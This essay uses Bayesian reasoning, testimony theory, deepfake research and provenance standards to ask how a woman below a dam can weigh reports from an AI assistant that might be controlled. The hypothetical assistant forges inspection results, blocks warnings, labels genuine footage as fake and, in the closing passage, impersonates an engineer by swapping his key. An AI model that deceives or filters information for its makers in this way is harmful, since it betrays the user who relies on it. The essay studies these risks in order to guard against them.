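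Her decisions are easier to shift, because they change only when her belief crosses a threshold. She acquits when she puts the probability of guilt at 30 per cent and would also acquit at zero, so the prosecutor loses nothing by showing her that 40 of the defendants are certainly innocent. Doing so lets him raise the probability for the other 60 to 50 per cent. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a source can benefit in this way whenever the receiver would not already do what it wants and small changes in her belief would not change her decision.

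The investigation changes 60 verdicts from acquittal to conviction but doesn't make the judge more accurate. Without it, she would acquit all 100 defendants and be right about 70. With it, she is right about all 40 she acquits and half of the 60 she convicts, which is again 70.

The same method would work on the woman below the dam. Suppose she is 80 per cent confident that the dam is sound but will stay only if her confidence is at least 90 per cent. She leaves if there is no inspection, and stays 80 per cent of the time if there is a perfect one. The assistant's makers could instead order an inspection that clears every sound dam but also four out of nine unsound ones. A clean report would then raise her confidence to exactly 90 per cent, and she would stay about 89 per cent of the time. If she were already willing to stay at 80 per cent, the makers would do best to order no inspection.

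Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor cannot distort or conceal the outcome once he has it, and that the judge knows how he investigated. The judge's protection from being misled depends on both assumptions. Suppose she wrongly believed that the investigation never pointed to an innocent person. She would be certain of guilt in 60 per cent of cases, and her average belief would be 60 per cent instead of 30. A source can therefore move a rational person's average belief by misleading her about its method.

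### A system that can fabricate

Once the assistant can forge reports, the woman has to allow for the possibility that the report has nothing to do with any inspection. Suppose that an honest assistant gives the right verdict on a dam 95 per cent of the time, whether the dam is sound or not, and that a controlling one always says "sound". Let c be the probability that hers is controlling. If the dam is sound, she hears "sound" from a controlling assistant every time and from an honest one 95 per cent of the time. If the dam is unsound, she hears it from a controlling assistant every time and from an honest one only 5 per cent of the time. So:

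likelihood ratio of "sound" = (c + 0.95(1 − c)) / (c + 0.05(1 − c))

The verdict "unsound" can come only from an honest assistant, so the chance of honesty appears on both sides of the fraction and cancels out:

likelihood ratio of "unsound", in favour of a fault = 0.95(1 − c) / 0.05(1 − c) = 19

If she starts out 80 per cent confident that the dam is sound, the results are as follows.

| Probability of control (c) | Ratio of "sound" | Her confidence after "sound" | Ratio of "unsound" | Her confidence after "unsound" |
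|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 98.7% | 19 | 17% |
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 96.3% | 19 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 88.1% | 19 | 17% |
| 1 | 1 | 80% | She never hears it | She never hears it |

Even a one-in-ten chance of control reduces the strength of a "sound" report as evidence by about two thirds. Making an honest assistant more accurate would help only up to a point. The top of the fraction can't be more than 1 and the bottom can't be less than c, the chance of control, so the ratio can't be more than 1/c. At a one-in-ten chance of control, a "sound" report from this assistant can multiply her odds by at most ten.

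Asking the same assistant again doesn't overcome this limit. Suppose the assistant is either always honest or always controlling, and an honest assistant's errors are independent. If the chance of control is one in ten, two clean reports favour a sound dam by a ratio of 8.9, but ten favour it by 6.4 and fifty by only 1.7. Even if the dam is sound, an honest assistant that is wrong one time in twenty has about a 92% chance of raising at least one false alarm in fifty reports. Fifty clean reports are therefore evidence that the assistant is controlling. Agreement between several witnesses can be stronger evidence, but only if the system does not control them all.

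Bad news from the assistant is equally strong evidence however much the woman suspects it of being controlling, unless she is certain that it is. On these assumptions, bad news also shows her that the assistant is honest, because a controlling one would never have told her. People ordinarily give extra weight to an admission that harms the person making it, as when a car salesman tells a customer that the cheaper model would suit her better. If the assistant's makers want the woman to stay, she can likewise give extra weight to anything it tells her that would make her more likely to leave.

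If the assistant's makers might want her to leave, perhaps so that they can buy her land cheaply, the table no longer applies. Suppose the chance of control is again one in ten, but a controlling assistant is equally likely to always say "sound" or always say "unsound". Either verdict then has a ratio of about 9.5, so she can rely on "sound" more than before and on "unsound" only half as much. The makers might also have the assistant admit to small faults so that she will trust it about large ones. If she thinks this likely, she should give those admissions less weight too.

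### When a less credible source is more useful

Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022) show in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* that a receiver of information, like the woman, can do better with a source she trusts less. They imagine a country's leader who wants a foreign firm to invest as much as possible. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm can make a large investment, counted as 2, a small one, counted as 1, or none. A large investment earns 1 if the economy is good and loses 1 if it is bad, while a small one earns 3/4 or loses 1/4. The firm therefore makes the large investment if it is at least 75 per cent confident that the economy is good, none if it is at least 75 per cent confident that the economy is bad, and the small one in between.

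The leader asks the central bank for a report and decides how informative it will be. If the bank is fully independent, her best choice is a report that gives the right answer 75 per cent of the time. After good news, the firm is just confident enough to make the large investment, and after bad news it still makes the small one. On average, it invests 3/2 and earns a profit of 1/4, the same profit it would have earned with no report.

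Now suppose there is a one-in-three chance that the leader can secretly tell the bank what to say. The firm knows the odds but not whether she has interfered. She would always send good news when she interfered, so if she commissioned the same report, good news would leave the firm only 62.5 per cent confident and it would make the small investment. To get the large investment, she has to commission a report that reveals the true state of the economy whenever the bank is left alone. Good news then makes the firm exactly 75 per cent confident, and after bad news the firm is certain that it should not invest. Its average profit rises from 1/4 to 1/3, while its average investment falls from 3/2 to 4/3. Lipnowski and colleagues call this productive mistrust.

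The benefit disappears if the firm trusts the bank any less. When the chance of interference is more than one in three, even a perfect report cannot make good news convincing enough to justify a large investment. The leader then does best by telling the firm nothing, so the firm makes the small investment and its profit falls back to 1/4. The leader's average result drops suddenly from 4/3 to 1.

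The firm benefits because it has a middle option. With an independent bank, the leader can keep the small investment even after bad news, so she has no reason to let the firm find out for certain that the economy is bad. The woman in the earlier example can only stay or leave, so she would not gain from mistrust, though she might if she could also stay but sleep upstairs with a bag packed. The assistant's makers wanted a clean report for every sound dam and for four ninths of unsound ones. If the assistant sometimes overruled the inspectors, the makers could order a stricter inspection and still have the same proportion of unsound dams pass, so a clean report would be equally strong evidence that a dam was sound. If the assistant overruled the inspectors more than four ninths of the time, she would leave even after a clean report, as she would have done without any report.

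In both cases, the receiver knows how likely interference is, and the people behind the source know that she knows, so her mistrust can give them a reason to commission better evidence. If she had only a vague suspicion and they didn't know about it, they would have no reason to change the inspection.

### What she must already know about the system's aims

All of these calculations start from assumptions about what the source is trying to achieve. Yudkowsky uses the Monty Hall problem to show how much these assumptions can matter. A contestant picks door 1 out of three, one of which has a prize behind it. The host opens door 2, which is empty, and offers to let her switch to door 3. She sees the same thing whatever rule the host is following, but whether she should switch depends on the rule. If he always opens an empty door that she did not pick, she should switch, because door 3 now has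 a two-thirds chance of hiding the prize. If he always opens door 2 whatever is behind it, the remaining doors are equally likely to hide the prize. If he opens a door only when she has already picked the prize, she should stay with door 1.

An essay in Phenomenal World describes a more confusing source. Someone flips a fair coin, looks at it, and says with a slight grin that you might want to think about heads. He may be giving an honest hint. The grin may mean he is trying to trick you, in which case the coin probably landed tails. Or he may expect you to notice the grin and suspect a trick, in which case it probably landed heads. You can't tell from his words or grin how many steps ahead he is thinking. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, a reader raises a similar problem for the clever arguer. If the listener treats weak arguments for box A as evidence for box B, the owner of box B can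 pay someone to argue badly for box A.

So the woman needs some idea of who built the assistant and what they want from her, and she has to get it from something the assistant didn't supply. She might have read its contract before it took over her post, or know that its makers own land in the valley. Without something like this, she has no good reason to set c at one in ten rather than nine in ten, and a clean report is much stronger evidence at one value than at the other. She can use Bayesian reasoning to combine a view of the assistant's aims with its reports, but she has to get that view from somewhere else.

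Even a woman with well-founded beliefs about the assistant could not always do the calculation exactly. Abram Demski argues in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* that no computable reasoner, meaning one whose beliefs a computer program could work out, can reason exactly about filtered evidence. The difficulty comes from the range of rules a speaker might be following. Suppose a listener takes seriously every rule a computer could follow, including a program that prints one mathematical theorem after another forever. If she assumes that the speaker is honest and is running that program, she must be certain of everything it will ever print, and certain that anything it will ever deny is false. Logicians have proved that for some programs, no computation can sort statements in this way. She therefore cannot compute beliefs that are consistent and cover all the possible rules.

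This does not affect the calculations about the dam, because each involves at most three rules. A person can reason well about a short list of rules, but the assistant may be following one that isn't on it. If the woman considers only two rules, reporting honestly and always saying "sound", she will treat a report of a fault as proof that the assistant is honest. Makers who wanted her out of the valley and knew how she reasoned could then get her to leave just by having the assistant report a fault.

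## Other people's word and recordings as evidence

If the woman wants to learn about her assistant from another source, she will mostly have to rely on other people. The dam's chief engineer does too. He takes readings that technicians made with factory-calibrated gauges and compares them with concrete tests from before he was born. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig pointed to a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. He concluded that either a group can know something that none of its members knows, or a person can know something for which only other people have the evidence.

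On either option, knowledge depends on a network of people and records that corrects many of its own mistakes. If a technician misreads a gauge, next month's reading will probably look odd and someone will check. But the assistant controls what reaches the woman from everyone in the network, so it doesn't have to corrupt any of them. Even if the engineers are honest, the logbook is accurate and the cousin is worried, she may still learn nothing from any of them.

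### Hume and Reid on believing witnesses

David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), held that people's only good reason to believe witnesses is their experience that reports usually match the facts. He thought a witness deserves less belief if other witnesses contradict him, if his character is doubtful, if he hesitates or insists too strongly, or if he has an interest in what he claims.

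The woman can apply Hume's standard to her six years with the assistant. When it forecast rain, it usually rained, and when it told her the chemist's was closed, she found the door locked. But she has never been able to check a report about seepage inside the dam, and the assistant's makers had nothing to gain from lying about the chemist's. The assistant's record therefore gives her a reason to believe the forecast and very little reason to believe the inspection report.

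C. A. J. Coady objected in *Testimony* (1992) that hardly anyone has done the checking Hume asks for, since people have compared only a tiny fraction of the reports they believe with the facts. If "experience" means the experience of humanity in general, people know about that only because others have told them, and Hume has assumed what he set out to justify. The woman has to be especially careful about what she counts as a check. If she counts a forecast as accurate because the next day's news on her screen mentioned the rain, she is using one of the assistant's reports to check another.

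Thomas Reid argued in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764) that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them. If trust came from experience, he reasoned, small children would be the hardest people to convince and adults would grow more trusting with age, but the opposite is true. Experience teaches people when to withhold trust. On Reid's view, the woman needs no evidence of a speaker's honesty before she believes him, but she should stop if she finds a reason to doubt him.

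If a woman has never heard that her assistant can rewrite reports, Reid's view allows her to take the clean report at face value, but Hume's does not. Once she has read the contract, the two philosophers more or less agree that she shouldn't, because for Reid the contract defeats her default trust in the report, and for Hume it is a sign that someone has a stake in what she is told.

Reid's argument also may not cover the assistant at all. He thought lying goes against human nature and needs a motive, but a machine has only the tendencies its makers gave it, deliberately or otherwise. Perhaps she should apply his principle to the cousin and treat the assistant as a kind of postal service. She may then trust whatever her cousin tells her, but that does not help her decide whether her cousin wrote the letter.

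### Inferring something from not having heard

People also learn from the absence of reports. If the bridge in the next valley had collapsed on Tuesday, the woman would expect to have heard by Friday, so if she hasn't, she can conclude that it is standing. Sanford Goldberg examines this inference in *Relying on Others* (2010) and in the essay "If that were true I would have heard about it by now". The inference depends on what he calls coverage. Roughly, someone reliable must be looking out for events of that kind and ready to report them, enough time must have passed for the report to spread, and the person must be in a position where it would have reached her.

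Suppose she would have a 95 per cent chance of hearing within a week if the engineers had found a crack, and that nobody raises false alarms. A week without news then has a likelihood ratio of 20 (1 divided by 0.05) in favour of the engineers having found no crack. The neighbours' silence is a good sign because neighbours mostly pass on alarming news, whereas a seller's silence about his product is a bad sign because sellers announce good news.

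Suppression makes the inference fail at the last condition. The engineers may have found the crack and warned everyone, and the cousin may have written twice, but the woman is no longer in a position to hear about it. If she is certain that the assistant would block such news, the ratio is 1. If she thinks there is a one in ten chance that it would, the probability of hearing nothing despite a crack rises from 0.05 to 0.145, and the ratio falls to about 6.9. If she thinks the chance is one in two, the ratio falls to 1.9.

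Blocking a message takes less skill than forging one, since the assistant does not have to imitate the cousin's style or know the name of her dog. A blocked message also leaves the woman nothing to examine. But if the town had been evacuated, she would have noticed the empty street, whatever was on her screen. She can still infer from silence that an event has not happened if she would have learned of it through a channel the assistant does not control. She cannot rule out seepage in this way if only four engineers know about it.

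### When agreement stops helping

Several people agreeing is normally much better evidence than one person insisting. Suppose each witness is right about the dam 80 per cent of the time, whether or not it is sound, and their mistakes are independent. One witness's report that the dam is sound has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Three such reports together have a ratio of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. If the woman was 80 per cent confident beforehand that the dam was sound, the three reports should make her more than 99 per cent confident.

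Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that one system speaks through all of them and always gives the answer "sound". For n witnesses who all give that answer:

likelihood ratio = (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8ⁿ) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2ⁿ)

| Witnesses, all saying "sound" | Ratio if independent | Ratio with a 10% chance of control | Her confidence, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.9 | 92.1% |
| 2 | 16 | 5.0 | 95.2% |
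| 3 | 64 | 5.2 | 95.4% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 3.9 | 94.0% |
| 10 | about 1 million | 2.0 | 88.7% |

The last column allows for the chance of control. The third witness adds almost nothing, and each later witness weakens the case, for the same reason that fifty clean reports from one assistant did. Ten independent witnesses would all call a sound dam sound only about 11 per cent of the time, but a system that speaks through all ten would make them agree every time. After ten identical answers, the probability that she is dealing with such a system rises from 10 per cent to about 56 per cent.

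Lachlan Gunn and colleagues studied this effect in *Too good to be true* (2016), with examples from archaeology, police identity parades and cryptography. If every witness picks out the same man, the police may have arranged the parade so that he stood out. The paper cites a rule of ancient Jewish law under which judges could not unanimously convict someone of a capital crime, because the lack of dissent suggested that something had gone wrong. Gunn and colleagues found that even a very small chance of a failure affecting all the observations makes high confidence hard to reach. They also found that some analyses of cryptographic software, which repeats a test many times to check that a number is prime, had underestimated the error rate by a factor of up to 2⁸⁰.

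Unlike a badly run identity parade, the assistant might respond to what the person weighing the evidence thinks of it. Suppose nine of the ten witnesses call the dam sound and one disagrees. If a controlling system never allows dissent, the single objection proves that no such system is present, and the ratio jumps from 2.0 to about 65,000. A system trying to get the woman to stay therefore has reason to include one neighbour who disagrees. If she thinks a controlling system would always do this, the ratio for nine against one is only 3.4.

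### Recordings as a check on what people say

A photograph seems to avoid these problems because it does not depend on anyone's honesty. Carlson (2021), in *Skepticism and the Digital Information Environment*, traces people's trust in recordings to how cameras work. Light from a scene strikes a sensitive surface, so the image depends on what was there. The photographer can choose a flattering angle or blur the background, but something must have been in front of the lens. People therefore trust recordings about as much as their own eyes and sometimes more, as when a football referee changes a decision after watching the replay.

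Regina Rini argued in 2020 that recordings are an "epistemic backstop" for testimony. As Carlson explains her view, a recording can confirm or contradict a particular witness's account, and because people expect someone to be recording most important events, they have a reason to be accurate even when nobody checks. An engineer who knows that a camera points at the dam will hesitate to report that a wet wall is dry.

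Rini expected deepfakes (AI-made images, audio and video that pass for recordings) to damage both functions. If the assistant can alter the camera's footage, a lazy engineer no longer has to worry about it, and altered footage of a dry wall could contradict an honest engineer who reported a leak. *Deepfakes and Democracy*, a 2025 article, disputes a wider forecast associated with her view, that fakes will throw elections into chaos. It finds no evidence that they have changed the result of one, even though fake audio was good enough years ago for fraudsters to imitate an energy company's chief executive and get an employee to send them money. Its explanation is that politics in many countries already contains so much spin and lying that a few fakes make little difference.

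This is good evidence against the forecast about elections, but weak evidence about the backstop. Voters who expect politicians to lie may never have relied on recordings to keep politicians honest. A court, an insurer or a woman below a dam relies on recordings more.

### What fakes do to genuine recordings

Don Fallis, also writing in 2020, gave a simple account of the damage. Let S be an event and R a recording that appears to show it. The information that R carries about S depends on:

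P(R | S) / P(R | not S)

This is the likelihood ratio again. Deepfakes raise the lower term, so recordings carry less information.

Carlson objects that the numerator, the chance that a real event is recorded, has risen too. Nearly everyone now carries a camera, and in May 2019 people were uploading 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute. Suppose the chance that a leak at a dam would be filmed was one in a thousand in 1980 and is one in two today, while the chance of a convincing film of a leak that never happened has risen from one in a million to one in ten thousand. Fakes would be a hundred times more likely than before, but the ratio would still have risen from 1,000 to 5,000. Carlson conjectured in 2021 that something like this was true of recordings generally, which would mean that the problem Fallis describes did not exist yet.

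That conjecture looks less safe now. Carlson assumed that a video deepfake needed a large library of recordings of the person in it, which protected people who weren't famous. Infobae's *El forense digital Hany Farid reconoce que ya no confía* (2026), relaying a New York Times profile of the digital forensics specialist, reports that anyone can now build a false digital identity from one photograph and ten seconds of audio. Farid estimates that half of the widely viewed material on the internet is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*. His estimate suggests that the lower term of Fallis's ratio has risen a great deal since Carlson wrote, though it doesn't measure the ratio itself.

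Carlson's second objection is that if the trouble were only a low ratio, people could fix it by flooding the internet with genuine videos, perhaps by having AI systems operate cameras everywhere. Besides sounding nightmarish, this would not help anyone tell whether a given video was real. The objection works if Fallis is talking about recordings in bulk, but it doesn't affect the ratio for one particular recording. The woman wants to know how likely she would be to see this dry grey wall if the real one were wet. If the assistant would show it to her either way, the ratio is 1, however many genuine videos there are of other things.

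Carlson treats deepfakes as a sceptical hypothesis, like the demon, and applies the underdetermination argument to recordings. If viewers can't tell a good fake from a recording, a video that appears to show a politician admitting to a crime doesn't justify them in believing that he did. Carlson thinks the argument works even if nobody has faked anything, just as the demon argument works even if there is no demon. He borrows an image from the philosopher Barry Stroud, of a man who wakes up locked in a room full of television sets. The man can switch on more sets and find that the pictures agree, but he can't learn anything about the outside from them unless he knows something about how they are connected to it. The woman in the dam case is in almost the same position, except that she can go outside.

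Carlson's argument would rule out too much knowledge if the mere possibility of a fake were enough to defeat it. The father at the zoo could dismiss the possibility of disguised mules because zoos do not normally paint mules. Similarly, a viewer may be unable to tell a clip of a stranger's lawn from a perfect fake and still know that nobody would bother to fake it. A fake is harder for the woman to dismiss because the assistant's makers may have a reason to create one.

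Carlson thinks the parallel with the demon is incomplete. No observation could expose the demon, whereas experts can usually expose a deepfake, though perhaps not before the polls close. People also built the system that circulates recordings, so they can change it. He suggests tracking a recording's provenance (its origin and editing history), which engineers now try to do by having cameras digitally sign their files. He admits that people will find ways to game any such system.

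### Sources that vouch for recordings

Some philosophers think Rini has the relation between recordings and testimony partly backwards. Keith Raymond Harris argued in 2021 that a video's power as evidence depends on its source as well as its content. A blurry video from a trusted newspaper may convince more people than a realistic one from a dubious account. If so, viewers can cope with deepfakes by being careful about whom they trust, as they have always had to be with the written word.

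Courts took this approach to photographs from the start. Interviewed by Naudet (2026) in *Can We Still Trust Images?*, the media scholar Sandra Ristovska explains that late-nineteenth-century American law allowed a photograph only to illustrate what a witness said, not to prove anything by itself. Later, when surveillance cameras began to film places where no witness was present, courts made the "silent witness" exception, which allows a recording to prove a fact on its own. A recording from an automatic camera on an empty dam would need the same exception.

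However, the vouching has to be careful. In January 2026, federal immigration agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive care nurse. The cable channel MS NOW broadcast a portrait of him that an AI model had altered, broadening his shoulders, tanning his skin and garbling the lettering on his shirt. PetaPixel's *This AI-Enhanced Photo of Alex Pretti Was Aired by Major News Outlets* (2026) reports that the channel said it took the picture from the internet without realising it had been altered. The Daily Mail and International Business Times used the same picture. A viewer who saw it in all three places might have counted three sources, although none of the outlets had checked it.

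Harris's reply is right about people who can reach the sources they trust. The woman trusts her cousin, and if her cousin stood in the kitchen and said "I took this on Sunday", the photograph of the wall would be good evidence. But when the photograph and her cousin's assurance both arrive on the screen, the assistant could have fabricated both.

### Real evidence dismissed as fake

Once convincing fakes exist, anyone embarrassed by a genuine recording can call it a fake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the liar's dividend. Carlson quotes a thought experiment by the journalist Philip Ewing, in which a real clip of a candidate behaving badly appears the night before an election and the candidate points to all the recent talk of fabricated video. Proof that the clip is real might arrive a day or two later, after people have voted.

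The liar does not need to fake anything, because other people's fakes have already weakened the evidence. Suppose the woman is 80 per cent confident that the dam is sound when a neighbour sends her a genuine film of water running down its face. If the dam is unsound, the chance that a film like this, real or fake, would reach her is 30 per cent. If the chance is only one in a thousand when the dam is sound, the film is 300 times as likely to reach her if the dam is unsound, and she should become nearly 99 per cent confident that it is unsound. If fake films of disasters are so common that the chance is one in ten when the dam is sound, the film is only three times as likely to reach her if the dam is unsound, and her confidence that it is unsound should rise to only about 43 per cent.

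A controlling system can discredit a genuine recording instead of suppressing it. The assistant could leave the neighbour's film where it is and add a note that the dam in it is computer-generated. The woman might believe the note, particularly if the assistant had shown her several films that month that really were fake. Blocking the film is risky because the neighbour might mention it to her in the street. If he mentions it after she has read the note, she may just feel sorry for him.

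### A missile in Minab

Farid, who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, worked on two cases in 2026 that show how people check recordings. On 8 March, Mehr News, an Iranian state agency, released a seven-second video of a missile hitting a building in the city of Minab. A strike there had destroyed a girls' school just over a week earlier, killing between 165 and 180 people, according to Iranian state media. President Trump blamed Iran. NPR's *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound* (2026) reports that the weapon looked like a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile. If the video was real, it was evidence about who had fired.

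Farid's first instinct was that the video was fake, because he had spent the previous days looking at AI-generated bombings and plane crashes. Gândul's *Avertismentul unui expert mondial în demascarea deepfake-urilor*, another account of the New York Times profile, describes how he checked it. The camera shook like a handheld phone, and the shadows fitted the geometry of the scene. The missile flew at a steady speed, and measuring its pixels gave a length of about 18 feet, the right length for the weapon it appeared to be. He also matched the surroundings to a street in Minab.

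Farid also checked the sound. Light crosses a few hundred metres in about a millionth of a second, but sound takes about a second to travel 340 metres, so a camera that far from an explosion records the bang about a second after the flash. He calculated the expected delay from the camera's position, and the delay in the video was consistent with it. Someone faking the scene might easily put the bang and the flash together, as films usually do.

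Everything pointed to the video being real, but Farid wrote only that he had found no conclusive evidence that it was fake or manipulated. By then he had watched it at least a hundred times, other specialists had checked his calculations, and the video had been viewed more than a million times. According to Infobae, he could not bring himself to declare it authentic.

His tests have the same kind of limit as the assistant's clean reports. Passing them all rules out careless fakes. But if one fake in ten comes from someone who knows the tests and gets the shadows, the size and the delay right, a real video is at most 10 times as likely to pass as a fake one, no matter how many tests of this kind he adds or how many times he rewatches the video.

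Better evidence came from outside the video. The research group Bellingcat and then NPR located the scene independently, and details such as the sign at the entrance to a clinic matched what was already known about the place. Satellite images from the company Planet suggested that a precision strike had hit several buildings, including the clinic, and Mehr News had no control over the satellites. NPR also noticed that AI-generated war videos rarely contain the particular details of an obscure street, a useful clue for now, though better software could remove it.

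The location also showed that the video's caption was wrong. Mehr captioned the video as the moment the missile struck the school, and several later accounts repeated this. NPR found that the building in the video was probably the clinic, inside a compound next to the school, and that smoke was already rising from where the school stood. The video itself appears to be genuine, but it is filtered evidence, since a government with an obvious interest chose to release it. That is no reason to think the missile was somebody else's.

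### A gun that was not there

In the other case, someone asked an AI tool to sharpen a blurry frame from one of several real bystander videos of the shooting of Pretti. The resulting image, in which Pretti appears to hold a handgun, spread across social media. Briceño (2026), in *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun*, found that videos from different angles show a phone in his hand before agents tackled him. He did own a gun, which an agent took from the holster on his belt. The Department of Homeland Security had claimed that he approached officers with a handgun, so the false detail concerned the main point in dispute.

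Farid told the news agency AFP that the picture was an AI-enhanced version of a real frame, according to Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026). The frame had too few pixels to show what was in the man's hand. An AI model that "enhances" such a frame generates a new picture, filling the gaps with details that are plausible given its training images. It can therefore add a gun whether the man held a gun or a phone, so to that extent the picture is not evidence that he held a gun, even though its sharpness leads the viewer to think she has learned more.

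This complicates Carlson's point about causal connection. He worried about images with no real event behind them, but much of this image depended on a real event. The agents and their rough positions came from the street, while the model added the gun. A viewer therefore needs to know both that an image derives from a genuine recording and that the detail she cares about does.

The fake image could mislead people without anyone intending to deceive them. Its maker may only have wanted a clearer view, and people on both sides shared it. A retired general posted it in reply to government officials' statements. Goldhamer and Chopra (2026), in *'Misrepresent reality'*, report that Senator Dick Durbin displayed it on the Senate floor while condemning the killing. Although one of the agents in it has no head, his staff had not noticed that it was altered.

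Investigators could settle what Pretti was holding because several people had filmed him from different places and no single party controlled their phones. The woman's neighbours could each film the dam wall for the same purpose. If she watched ten films on their phones and they agreed, she would have little doubt about the face of the wall. If the assistant delivered the films, and there was one chance in ten that it was controlling what they showed, they would give her a ratio of about 2, the same as the ten witnesses.

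## Whether any check can escape the system's control

The woman can watch her neighbours' films on their own phones, but she can't collect everything in person. The gauge readings, the engineers' letters and last spring's log all reach her through the assistant, and she would like a way to test them. Cryptographers and computer scientists have worked on such problems since the 1970s, and a few of their methods let a person check claims made by a far more capable machine.

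### What a digital signature shows

A digital signature depends on a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. A common method turns any file into 64 characters, and changing a single pixel or comma produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. The woman can also use hashes without signatures. Suppose she copied the hash of last spring's inspection log onto a card when the log came out. If she calculates the hash again today and it doesn't match the card, the log has changed. If it matches, she is looking at the log she saw last spring, although it may have been false even then.

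To sign a report, an engineer needs two linked numbers, a private key he keeps secret and a public key he gives to everyone. His software combines the private key with the report's hash to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can test whether the signature fits the report. If the assistant changes "seepage" to "no seepage", the hash changes and the test fails. Without the private key, the assistant can't practically make a new signature that fits. A valid signature therefore shows that someone who had the private key signed exactly this report. It doesn't show that the report is true, that the key belongs to the engineer, or that nobody has stolen it.

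Provenance standards apply the same method to recordings. The main one comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. Under its technical specification, *Content Credentials*, a suitable camera records statements about a photograph, such as details of the camera, and adds hashes that tie them to the image. It lists these in a document, signs the document and stores everything inside the image file. Editing software can add a signed record of each later change. The recipient runs a program, the validator, that tests the signatures and hashes. The validator also examines the signer's certificate, in which an issuing organisation states that a key belongs to a particular signer. C2PA keeps a list of issuers for this purpose.

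The specification covers only whether the record belongs to the file, has the right form and is free from tampering. Viewers have to judge for themselves whether the information in it is reliable. Poynter, an American journalism institute, compares such a record to a nutrition label and notes that AI-generated images can carry these records too.

A correctly signed photograph of a dry wall might therefore show another dam, the dry end of this one, or a large print of a picture from years ago. Sony's Camera Verify service tries to rule out the print by using depth measurements from the moment of exposure to tell a solid scene from a flat picture or a screen. But according to Prim.hu's *Vége az AI-val generált kamu képeknek?*, the service gives information about how a photograph was made and does not guarantee that what it shows is true.

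Signing doesn't stop the assistant from selecting evidence either. It can pass on signed photographs of the dry end and hold back those of the wet end. It could also remove the signature from a photograph of the wet end, so the picture looks like any other image from the internet. Social media platforms already strip these records when people upload pictures, according to Digital Camera World's *Sony launches new image authenticity proof service*.

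### A signed picture of a pug flying a plane

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs under the C2PA standard. Eight days later the company confirmed a fault found by the photographer Adam Horshack. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) explains how he exploited it. He made an image with a camera that could not sign, moved the memory card to one that could, and used the multiple-exposure mode to overlay a second shot, taken with the lens cap on so that it was black and added nothing. The camera signed the combined image as a photograph it had taken, and the picture passed an official online verification tool.

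Horshack then used the same procedure to get the camera to sign a picture that no camera had taken. He generated an image of a pug in an airline pilot's uniform and converted it to Nikon's own file format. The signature was genuine in the sense that the right key had produced it.

Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates it had issued, but PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the available validators did not check for revoked certificates unless the user told them to. When Horshack forced the check, his pictures failed validation. heise online's *Photo news* found that other test sites continued to accept the pictures. The failures were in the camera's criteria for what counted as a photograph and in the validators' default settings, not in the mathematics of the signature.

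### Adoption and labelling law in late 2026

A missing signature is stronger evidence that a picture is fake when more genuine pictures are signed. Suppose fakes never carry a valid signature. If 2 per cent of genuine photographs do, a missing signature has a likelihood ratio of 0.98 and barely changes the viewer's odds that the picture is genuine. If 95 per cent do, the ratio is 0.05, and those odds fall to a twentieth of what they were.

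Photography in late 2026 is probably much closer to the low figure. Leica sold the first camera with C2PA signing in 2023, and the Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the standard, had more than 6,000 members by early 2026, according to Fstoppers' *What Is Truth in a Post-Photography World?*. But membership doesn't show how many pictures people sign. Sony opened its service to individual photographers only on 2 December 2026, and they have to buy a camera licence, which costs $24.99 a year in the United States. In July, IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, still described media organisations as "exploring" the technology. PhotoWorkout's *The iPhone Is Getting a 'This Is Real' Button in iOS 27* describes a similar feature in a test version of Apple's phone software. The user has to switch it on for each shot, and remote computers do the check. The woman below the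 dam would have to rely on the assistant both to send the picture to those computers and to return the verdict.

According to the European Commission, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the systems' audio, images, video and text so that a machine can detect the artificial origin, as reliably as is technically feasible. Those who use the systems must visibly label deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

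The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) set a deadline of 2 December 2026 for providers whose systems were already on the market to add the machine-readable marks. Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026), a law firm's guide, confirms that this period has ended. A voluntary code published on 10 June sets out how companies can comply. It includes an optional EU icon for labels, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026) reports that fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

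Infostart also explains how the marks work. Some are signed records attached to the file, as in C2PA. Others are slight changes to the pixels or sound that people can't perceive but that survive cropping and screenshots. To mark text, a program uses a secret key to bias the model's choice between words that would do equally well, and a detector with the matching key can find the resulting pattern. Rewriting the sentences, or translating them into English and back, destroys the pattern.

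If the assistant's makers sell it in the EU, its forged inspection report ought to carry such a mark. But makers willing to deceive her about a dam may also break a labelling law. She also couldn't tell from the mark whether the report was false, because an honest assistant would have to mark its summary of a real inspection too.

### Writing to the engineer through the assistant

A signature helps the woman only if she has the engineer's real public key. Suppose she has never met him and asks for it through the assistant. The assistant can then impersonate each of them to the other:

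1. The engineer sends his public key. The assistant keeps it and sends her a key of its own under his name.
2. The engineer writes that there is seepage at the north end, and signs the letter.
3. The assistant throws the letter away, writes that there is no seepage, and signs this with its own private key.
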